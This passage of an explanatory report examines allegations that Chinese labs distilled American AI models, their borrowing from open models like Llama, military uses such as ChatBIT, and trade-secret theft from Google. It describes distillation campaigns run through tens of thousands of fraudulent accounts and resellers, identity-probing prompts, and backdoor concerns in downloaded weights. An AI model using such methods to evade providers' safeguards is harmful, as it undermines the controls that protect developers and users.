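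OpenAI gave the committee a fuller account in a memo of 12 February 2026. Its internal review suggested that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had hidden their origin by connecting through intermediaries, and that employees had written code to collect answers automatically. OpenAI had also seen other large Chinese developers and university laboratories behave in ways consistent with distillation, according to the memo as quoted in Mahmood (2026), *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. Some of them were using its models to filter training data and to stand in for human raters. OpenAI declined to comment on the memo and DeepSeek did not immediately respond, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

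Hiding where a request comes from is weak evidence of distillation, because OpenAI doesn't serve customers in China and even an engineer there who wanted ordinary help with a program would have to do it. Automated collection by a competitor's staff is more suspicious, but Bloomberg's account of the memo doesn't give the number of requests or link particular answers to a particular DeepSeek model. OpenAI was also describing how DeepSeek was preparing R1's successor, so the memo adds little to the original suspicion about R1.

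### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published much more. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), posted on 23 February, the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June it wrote to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee about Alibaba. According to the Reuters article *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), Anthropic reported in the letter more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, and called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company. Alibaba did not immediately respond.

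The table also draws on *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, for what the Alibaba requests sought.

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought | Anthropic's link to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewordings | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
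| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted the company's product plans |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Agents' reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | Not in Reuters' account |

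The content of the DeepSeek requests is the most telling evidence. In some, the senders asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Ordinary customers rarely need this, but developers can use the resulting reasoning traces for fine-tuning. In other requests, the senders had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, as a reward model does during reinforcement learning. They also asked for harmless versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, which would be useful for training a model to comply with Chinese censorship.

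The case against MiniMax rests more on timing. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could later compare the traffic with the launch. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch quickly to better models, so this move is limited evidence of distillation.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and the developers reached it through resellers that run large numbers of accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic therefore had to decide which requests belonged to which developer, and it has not published the rules it used. It says distillation differs from normal use in its volume, repetition and narrow focus. It also says it linked each of the three campaigns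 to a company with high confidence, in some cases because other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

The Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days, but only about 26 a day for each account. A busy office worker could use Claude that much. The accusation therefore depends on showing that thousands of accounts were acting together, which outsiders cannot check.

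The counts may also include some ordinary work. In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI write that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its own software development. Such an assistant can make dozens of requests during one task. Using it that way may break Anthropic's rules, but it isn't distillation unless MiniMax also trained on the answers.

DeepSeek, the company that started the dispute, has by far the smallest count, at 150,000 exchanges. That is less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train the small models it distilled from R1. The exchanges could still have been valuable if DeepSeek chose its questions well, and it may have collected more from other providers. Anthropic's figures are minimums and cover only its own service, and SCSP labels them as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

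### The agencies' advisory

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies in Anthropic's February post, and said which American models each company had used.

Some details suggest that the agencies had sources besides the American companies' logs. For example, they describe Chinese developers checking whether a provider had tampered with its answers, which the provider would have difficulty seeing from outside. But the entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot only list models and skills. They don't say how many requests there were or how the agencies connected those requests to each company.

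The agencies also judge that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they do not say that Beijing ordered them. In American intelligence reports "likely" normally means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, though the agencies give no number here. The government could easily have known of the campaigns, because newspapers had been reporting the accusations since January 2025 and American officials raised them with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026.

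Their boldest judgement is that distillation is at the core of the six companies' development. They infer this from the "sheer scale of these campaigns and their sophistication". The inference is weak, because scale measures how hard a company tried to collect answers, not how much its models gained from them. Collecting answers costs little compared with training a large model, so a developer might collect millions for a modest improvement. A direct test would compare the same model trained with and without the American models' answers, and only the Chinese companies could run it.

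A little indirect evidence suggests that Chinese companies depend on distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter attributed this partly to better safeguards against distillation, which would mean Z.AI had been relying on answers from American models. This claim comes from a single anonymous source, who also expected the new American limits on computing power to cause further delay. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several.

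### Do the dates fit?

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Most of the 12 did not exist when R1 and V3 first came out. The list could still be right if the agencies meant the new versions of both that DeepSeek released later. Comparing the models' release dates can show whether the timing fits.

| Date | DeepSeek release | American models on the agencies' list |
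|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | |
| 24 February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | |
| April 2025 | | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews |
| 22 May 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | |
| 9 July 2025 | | Grok 4 |
| 5 August 2025 | | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 7 August 2025 | | GPT-5 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
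| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | |

The claim about V3 makes sense if it includes later versions, because DeepSeek could have used answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for V3.2, which came out in December 2025. Later versions don't explain the claim about R1, because the last one came out in May 2025, only six days after Claude Sonnet 4 and before Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those four models all came out after the middle of 2025, so they don't fit the agencies' own dates either.

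The agencies' list of models fits the original R1 worst. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini", if the agencies mean GPT-4o mini, were available in time to help train it. The list omits OpenAI's o1, then the leading reasoning model and the natural choice to distill for a developer that wanted to copy reasoning. It also includes "GPT-4 Nano", a name OpenAI has never used. The nearest match is GPT-4.1 nano.

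The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. The agencies write that the company used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model in late 2025, but M2 came out on 27 October, before Gemini 3 Pro's release on 18 November. They may have meant M2.1, which followed in December.

Most likely, someone merged observations from different months and used R1, V3 and M2 as loose names for whole families of models. That would be careless, but it wouldn't make the observations false. Still, the advisory doesn't reliably show which American model helped which Chinese one.

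The dates leave just enough time for the accusation about Kimi K3 to be true. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of copying Anthropic's Fable model. The agencies repeated in September that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 for K3. Fable 5 became public in June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Anthropic disabled Fable worldwide for part of that time, after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June. Moonshot had about six weeks at most, which is enough to collect answers and fine-tune on them but not to build a large model from scratch. Earlier Claude models, which are also on the agencies' list for Moonshot, could have contributed for much longer.

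### What Chinese researchers have published

Some of the strongest evidence comes from Chinese documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. One of them described the Shanghai experiment with o1. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then training a smaller model on those plans to organise such teams.

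The researchers had no reason to invent any of this, and Alibaba is one of the six companies in the advisory. But the papers were public, and they describe small models whose teachers were often one or two years old. They show that the practice is normal in China, but not what went into the companies' best models. Toner notes that academics everywhere distil commercial models for research, and that this is largely accepted when they aren't building a competing product.

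A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese teams because they can have an expensive American model answer a difficult question once, then reuse the answer many times in training. Reuters also found documents in which the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but does not tell companies to distil American models.

### Military use

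In an earlier review in August 2026, Reuters examined more than 80 papers and patent applications and found that several institutions linked to the Chinese military had collected the output of American models. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) summarises the findings.

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, had published its own review of Chinese papers three days earlier. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, gives these examples:

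- A team from a military unit that may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, used GPT-3.5 to train small models that summarise computer code. The team found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between the summaries.
- Researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police. They collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early relative of ChatGPT, corrected the weaker ones by hand and trained a model on the result.
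- Researchers at the North University of China, which has its roots in the weapons industry, distilled Claude into a text classifier that they proposed for monitoring social media.

These tools are narrow. A model that summarises code can be useful to an army, but it isn't comparable to Claude or ChatGPT. Cheung argues that the papers understate the current situation, because Chinese journals take one or two years to publish and the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. That argument is plausible, but it isn't evidence of what the military does now.

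Cheung's review also contains mistakes. It presents a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to avoid detection during distillation. The paper's title suggests it is about federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model, and how one of them could plant a flaw in the model and use distillation to hide it. Three of the review's endnotes also seem to be swapped, so the note for the claim about the Claude classifier cites a paper on attacks against military command systems.

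The Chinese military can also use Chinese commercial models, whatever their makers trained them on. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from another Washington think tank, reports that DeepSeek's models are now part of the army's healthcare system. SCSP finds documented state use of DeepSeek and Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. Cheung found that most of the surveillance research distils Chinese models. For example, engineers at a state-owned electronics group shrank one to run inside street cameras that pick out faces in a crowd.

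### Models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT

Chinese models sometimes misidentify themselves or their creators. When a team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used prompts designed to get past several models' training about their own identity, Alibaba's Qwen-Max said it was Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had created it. Cheung treats these answers as a sign of distillation, and Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, takes V3's answer as proof of large-scale distillation.

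When asked who made it, a language model gives the answer its training made most likely, whether or not it is correct. Since late 2022 people have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT conversations online, and in many of them the chatbot gives its name and maker. A company that collects web pages for pre-training collects these conversations too. Unless the company later trains its model thoroughly to give its correct name and maker, the model may give the name that appeared most often in its training data.

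In a statement in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says that it trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books. It says that some of these contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it did not include such answers on purpose.

A wrong name would therefore be expected whether a model's maker distilled ChatGPT or trained it only on web text. A careful distiller could delete the names before training, so a company whose model gives the correct name may still have distilled. Mahmood writes that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models in early 2025, which is too late to explain why V3 was already calling itself ChatGPT in December 2024. He also estimates that DeepSeek took only a few thousand samples from a few accounts, which hardly fits with large-scale distillation.

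A watermark would be better evidence. A provider can make its model favour certain words in a secret pattern that readers don't notice but a computer with the key can detect. Research cited by Cheung found that a model trained on watermarked text can inherit traces of the pattern. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in July 2026 that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. Cheung reports the remark but no published test. Anyone with the key should be able to run one, because the weights of most Chinese models are public. The test would still have to rule out that the pattern came from watermarked text the developer had picked up from the web.

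### The Chinese replies

DeepSeek made its most specific denial to the referees who reviewed its R1 paper for *Nature* in 2025. It told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). It acknowledged that the base model's training data included AI-written text from the web. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, said that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. But DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so readers can study the method but can't check what the model was trained on.

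DeepSeek's training method makes the denial credible. R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, learned to reason through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, so DeepSeek could train a model to reason without examples from American models. OpenAI was also hiding o1's full reasoning at the time, which made it harder to copy, though the Shanghai team found a partial workaround.

The denial is also limited to the use of reasoning examples from OpenAI to train R1. It doesn't cover other kinds of answers, other American companies or later models. DeepSeek could have told the referees the truth about R1 and still have sent Claude the 150,000 requests that Anthropic counted.

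The other companies have said less. Moonshot credits K3's gains to its own architecture. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* found no public rebuttal of the individual charges from any of the six companies or the Chinese government. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called the accusations smears and said that China's AI had developed through technological self-reliance, but she did not address the details. The Chinese embassy in Washington had already called a similar White House claim in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026) also dismissed that claim.

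China's Commerce Ministry responded in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (27 July 2026). It said that the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them. The argument about speed is somewhat persuasive for K3 and Fable 5, which came six weeks apart. It is much weaker in general, because a company can keep collecting answers from older models while it builds a new one. Mahmood argues the opposite, that only distillation would keep Chinese models a steady few months behind. But some American companies also trail the frontier, so a lag could occur with or without distillation.

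Chinese officials took a softer line in private. A US official told Reuters that at the Chengdu meeting they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

### The interests of both sides

Anthropic and OpenAI lose business when Chinese companies give away models that are nearly as good as theirs. Both sent their accusations to members of Congress who were considering policy on China or AI. Anthropic has long supported export controls on chips, and in its February post it used the distillation campaigns to argue for them. It argued that Chinese progress doesn't prove the controls have failed if that progress depends partly on answers from American models. The Next Web says the advisory helps American companies in the market by attributing Chinese models' low prices to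 theft. American developers also face lawsuits over their use of other people's writing without a licence.

The accusations may still be true. To make its accusation, Anthropic had to admit that tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its checks, which reflects badly on its own security. But the many reports on the subject provide less independent confirmation than they appear to, because Toner, Mahmood and SCSP all rely on Anthropic's counts, and FDD relies on OpenAI's memo. The main evidence from outside the American companies and government is in the Chinese papers, which are about smaller models.

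Chinese developers have reasons to keep quiet even if they did nothing unlawful. As Cheung points out, a company that admitted to building a leading model with American help would undermine Beijing's claim of technological self-reliance.

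## How much do Chinese labs take from open models and published research?

Chinese developers learned the basic methods of building language models from published research, much of it American, and some copied the design of Meta's Llama models. This borrowing was most visible in 2023 and 2024. Since then, much of the borrowing has been by American companies, which have built products on Chinese models and trained their own models on the Chinese models' answers.

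### What a downloaded model offers

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it, and a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes this cheap. A model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only part that training changes:

new W = W + B × A

In the 13-billion-parameter Llama, a typical W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or 26.2 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 81,920 numbers, 0.3 percent as many. A laboratory with a few chips can train A and B. An API customer can fine-tune a closed model only if the provider sells this as a service.

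A downloaded model is also easier to distill than one available only through an API. The developer sees the full reasoning trace and the probability of every token, which APIs usually hide, and can collect as many answers as its own chips can generate. The publisher can't cut off access and won't know that anyone is collecting answers. The files also show the model's architecture, including the number and size of its layers and how they connect.

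The weights don't show how to make the next model. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, points out that Meta disclosed almost nothing about Llama 2's training data and kept the training code private. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from Sequoia Capital, which invests in AI start-ups, argues that a company can keep using the version it downloaded without anyone's permission but falls behind if the publisher stops releasing new ones.

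### The early debt to American research

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, in 2017. OpenAI's early GPT models showed that a transformer trained to predict the next word could learn many tasks. OpenAI and later Google's DeepMind also published scaling laws, formulas that predict how good a model will be before anyone trains it. DeepMind's version, from its 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla, has this form:

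loss = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants that DeepMind estimated by training more than 400 models. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed number of chips has to choose between a larger model and more text. DeepMind found that the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter.

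A Chinese developer could read that answer without paying to train the 400 models. But it was only a starting point. By 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, developers of open models were training on about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio of text to parameters. Smaller models trained for longer are cheaper to run.

### Llama and Yi

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 and Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially, that July. The best-known Chinese borrower was 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. Its model Yi reached the top of a ranking of open models in November 2023, when the company was eight months old. A user called ehartford then pointed out on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, that Yi had exactly Llama's architecture except for two renamed components. An 01.AI manager apologised and said engineers had renamed parts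 of the code during experiments and forgotten to change them back.

A New York Times article, also published in The Japan Times (2024), concluded that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology by training its system with new data. EleutherAI replied that the newspaper had misread the discussion, because Meta invented none of the features that distinguish Llama 2 from the original transformer.

| Feature of Llama 2 | Purpose | Where it came from |
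|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Slightly better quality | Google, 2020 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Keeping track of word order | Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, 2021 |
| Pre-norm | More reliable training | Several groups, including Chinese academics with Microsoft Research Asia |
| Grouped-query attention | Cheaper answers for many users at once | Google, 2023 |

EleutherAI's account is more convincing. The participants compared names and structure, and none showed that Yi contained Llama's trained weights. Yi also had its own vocabulary, twice the size of Llama's, and 01.AI had assembled its own English and Chinese training text. Still, the copied design spared 01.AI some experiments and let customers run Yi with software written for Llama. The company credited the Llama community with reducing the work of building from scratch.

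### ChatBIT

The Chinese military's use of Llama caused more alarm. The Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described ChatBIT, a model for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. Its six developers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue.

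ChatBIT's developers probably started from the original Llama, whose weights leaked in 2023. Reuters calls the starting model Llama 2 but dates it to February 2023, when only the original existed. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also mentions Llama 2 but gives a training set of one trillion tokens, which matches the original. The original Llama was more than a year and a half old when Reuters reported on ChatBIT in November 2024.

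ChatBIT's test results were also less impressive than they sounded. Reuters reported that it beat some models that were about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4. Cheung identifies one of them as Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned version of the same small Llama. Vicuna's makers had made a much weaker claim, that it reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality with GPT-4 as the judge. ChatBIT was tested with BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model fine-tuned on military dialogue would pick up military vocabulary and could score well without reasoning any better. Cheung also describes two questions on which ChatBIT gave the better answer, but its developers chose those examples.

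Reuters found no evidence that the army had put ChatBIT into service. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) describes it as deployed but argues that it was not very worrying because DeepSeek-V2.5 already rivalled Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. An article in Just Security also argued that China's use of such an old model was no threat because its own developers had better ones. Meta called the role of a single outdated model "irrelevant" (Meyer, *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, 2024). Meta had an interest in saying so because members of Congress were citing ChatBIT as a reason to control exports of AI models.

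Other Chinese defence researchers experimented with Llama. Cheung describes a team at AVIC, the state aircraft maker, that used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program made the moment-to-moment decisions. In a simulation, this raised the score for successful jamming by 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO studied using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises.

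ChatBIT mainly showed the limits of licences. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it against an army that already had the files. The Chinese military gained a research tool, but there is no sign that it gained an ability Chinese companies could not have supplied.

### How ideas spread without files

A developer can also learn just from hearing that something works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one company makes a breakthrough, others know it is possible and put their effort into repeating it. It gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced the system within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

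OpenAI's o1 had the same effect on language models. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and disclosed that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and that its results improved with more training and longer reasoning. OpenAI kept the details of the method secret, yet DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training computation, although its figure for o1 is a guess. Even if DeepSeek copied none of o1's answers, it knew from OpenAI that the approach was worth a large investment.

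Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers can make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. Copying can remove a leader's advantage in methods, but if a published method makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a company with ten times the computing power still has a tenfold advantage. The follower also needs time to find out which details matter and then train a new model. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so other companies' discoveries have not removed their need to experiment.

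Epoch AI points out that American companies also benefit from Chinese research. They read Chinese papers and can study Chinese models, especially closely when the weights are public. Researchers move between the two countries in both directions. Published research may now help American companies more than Chinese ones, because the leading Chinese developers describe their methods in detailed technical reports, while OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about theirs.

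Chinese developers also learn from one another. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* reports that, according to people at Chinese labs, other labs often wait for DeepSeek's next release and build on it, with Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 as examples. The newsletter presents this as unverified. It also cites a description of K2.5 according to which Moonshot continued training its own earlier model on about 15 trillion tokens. If Moonshot borrowed from DeepSeek for K2.5, it probably borrowed the design, as Yi's developer did from Llama.

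The same people described a commercial route that involves neither open models nor distillation. An American company might pay a supplier about $10 million for expert-labelled training data, with one or two months of exclusive use. Chinese companies could then buy part of the same data for $1 million to $2 million. If this is common, it would explain some of the lag between American and Chinese models without any breach of terms. But these people spoke off the record and named no supplier.

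### Who builds on Chinese models

Developers now adapt Alibaba's Qwen models more than any other open family. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and counted the new versions other people derived from them. Qwen's share of each month's new versions rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 percent. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese models' popularity to performance comparable to that of the best closed models at little or no cost.

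These figures don't directly measure Western dependence. Lambert and Brand classify models by the country of the company that released them, not where their users are, so a Chinese student's version of Qwen counts as much as an American company's. Automated systems also download the same model repeatedly. Much of Qwen's lead comes from small models that run on modest hardware. Six of these Qwen models had as many downloads in February 2026 as all the models of six rival organisations combined. American models remain strong in some sizes, and OpenAI's larger GPT-oss was the most downloaded model with between 100 and 250 billion parameters. Lambert also runs a campaign for more American open models, which gives him a reason to stress the Chinese lead.

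But the trend has continued. By mid-2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 4.7 times as many as from Llama, according to Constellation Research.

Some well-known American products use Chinese weights. According to Brookings, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap". Sequoia Capital believes that most American AI start-ups use Chinese weights somewhere in their systems, but cites no survey. But many companies refuse to use Qwen or DeepSeek at all, even on their own computers, according to a warning from Lambert that Willison repeats in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*. One concern is a hidden backdoor, which inspecting the weights cannot rule out.

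### Inkling, an American student of Kimi

The clearest case of an American company learning from a Chinese model is Inkling, released in July 2026 by Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. The company already sold Tinker, a service for fine-tuning other developers' models, and had added Moonshot's Kimi K2 to it in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Thinking Machines states in its announcement of Inkling that it trained the model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then began post-training by fine-tuning it on synthetic data from open-weight models "including Kimi K2.5". Moonshot had published that model's weights and its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The fine-tuning came at the start of what Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) calls the "final training phase", before reinforcement learning with more than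 30 million attempts at tasks.

The first fine-tuning used only a small fraction of Inkling's total computing power, according to Thinking Machines. It may still have contributed a lot, because a small set of good examples can make the later reinforcement learning possible. The same reasoning applies to Chinese companies that started from Claude's answers. In Thinking Machines' published results, Inkling scored about the same as K2.5 on several benchmarks and much higher on others, including tests of computer terminal use (63.8 percent against 51.3) and instruction following (79.8 against 70.2).

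Thinking Machines also borrowed a Chinese design. The company says the mixture-of-experts part of its Inkling model "largely follows DeepSeek-V3". A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Inkling has 256 experts to choose from and activates six of them, plus two that are always on. Inkling therefore uses only 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for any one token.

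Inkling gives some support to the Chinese Commerce Ministry's claim that American companies distil Chinese models, though Thinking Machines did so openly. If Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's answers, some of what Inkling learned may have come indirectly from Claude, but nobody has measured this.

### What counts as taking

"Taking" is a poor word for most of what Chinese labs do with open models and published research. Google and OpenAI published their papers for others to use, and companies that release weights invite others to build on them. A Chinese company that fine-tunes an American open model within its licence is doing what Airbnb, an American company, does with Alibaba's Qwen.

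ChatBIT breached the terms of Meta's licence, as Meta said. Llama 2's licence also barred users from using the model's output to improve other language models, so open weights do not always come with permission to distil. Participants in the Yi discussion quoted that clause. They disputed whether Llama's licence also covered its architecture, although a Hugging Face engineer insisted that the licence did not apply to Hugging Face's own code for running Llama.

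Sequoia Capital points out that under these rules American start-ups may learn from Kimi, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms prohibit them from using GPT or Claude in the same way to build a competitor. Sequoia proposes that American companies sell training rights to approved Western developers, which would benefit the start-ups it invests in.

No security measure can recall weights that are already public, since copies exist on computers around the world. A government could only restrict future releases. The Foundation for American Innovation considered Llama 13B harmless but warned that publishing much more capable models would let China catch up overnight.

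### Are Chinese companies closing their models?

The leading Chinese companies were still publishing weights in late 2026, although some have begun to withhold models. Brookings explains that openness makes business sense because free models attract developers, who may then pay for support and cloud services. DeepSeek's success with R1 encouraged other companies to open their models, and Epoch AI reports that Baidu cited that success when it abandoned its commitment to closed models.

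Alibaba, by contrast, was showing signs by April 2026 of shifting towards closed releases. This matters more than a similar shift by another company would, because so many developers depend on Alibaba's Qwen models. But the change was partial, since Alibaba had published the weights for its large Qwen3.5 model only two months earlier.

Beijing could force a broader change. Chinese authorities have discussed limiting overseas access to advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report cited by Sequoia Capital. They have announced no final policy, and Moonshot was still free to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro in November.

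## Have model weights or trade secrets been stolen or leaked?

In January 2026, a jury found that a Google engineer had stolen trade secrets about the company's AI data centres while he was setting up a business in China. Leaks and break-ins have exposed weights, code and internal discussions at other Western companies. But there appears to be no public case of a closed frontier model's weights reaching China, although such a theft could easily stay secret.

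### What a thief could want

Someone who stole a model's weights would immediately have a working model without paying to train it, as Mahmood points out. The weights are also easy to carry. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on a portable drive. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model.

The advantage from stealing a model would last until Chinese developers reached the same level on their own. At the present lag, that would be about three to five months for the best publicly sold model. It could be longer for a model that its developer withholds. Someone who copied Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic's staff first had it, in February 2026, could have used it for eight months before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which has comparable hacking skills.

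Stealing methods and code would save a rival research. Mahmood notes that experiments use most of the computing power at many frontier developers, so a rival that learned which ideas worked could avoid much of that computing. It would still have to adapt the ideas and train a model. Methods are also harder to guard than weights, because many engineers need to know them to do their jobs. A stolen method would improve every model the thief trains, but the secret loses its value once rivals work it out for themselves, as DeepSeek did within months of o1's release.

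Chip and data-centre designs probably keep their value longest, since hardware changes more slowly than models, but they are the hardest to use. A thief needs a factory that can make the chips and engineers who can make thousands of them work together. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission in April that the machines that print the most advanced chips are also difficult to build, even from stolen designs, and that keeping them running takes decades of experience (Lohn, 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He also warned that companies are now writing this kind of experience down for AI agents to use, which gives thieves more to copy.

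### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen also known as Leon Ding, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the chips in its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files on 21 May 2022. He pasted their contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. By 2 May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that prosecutors later put the total at 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, more than 2,000 of which contained trade secrets.

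The files covered computing infrastructure, not model weights. Some described how Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs for itself, and the machines that hold them work. Others covered Google's systems for running large numbers of Nvidia-style graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A company with these documents would know a good deal about how Google trains its Gemini models so efficiently, but it would not have the models themselves.

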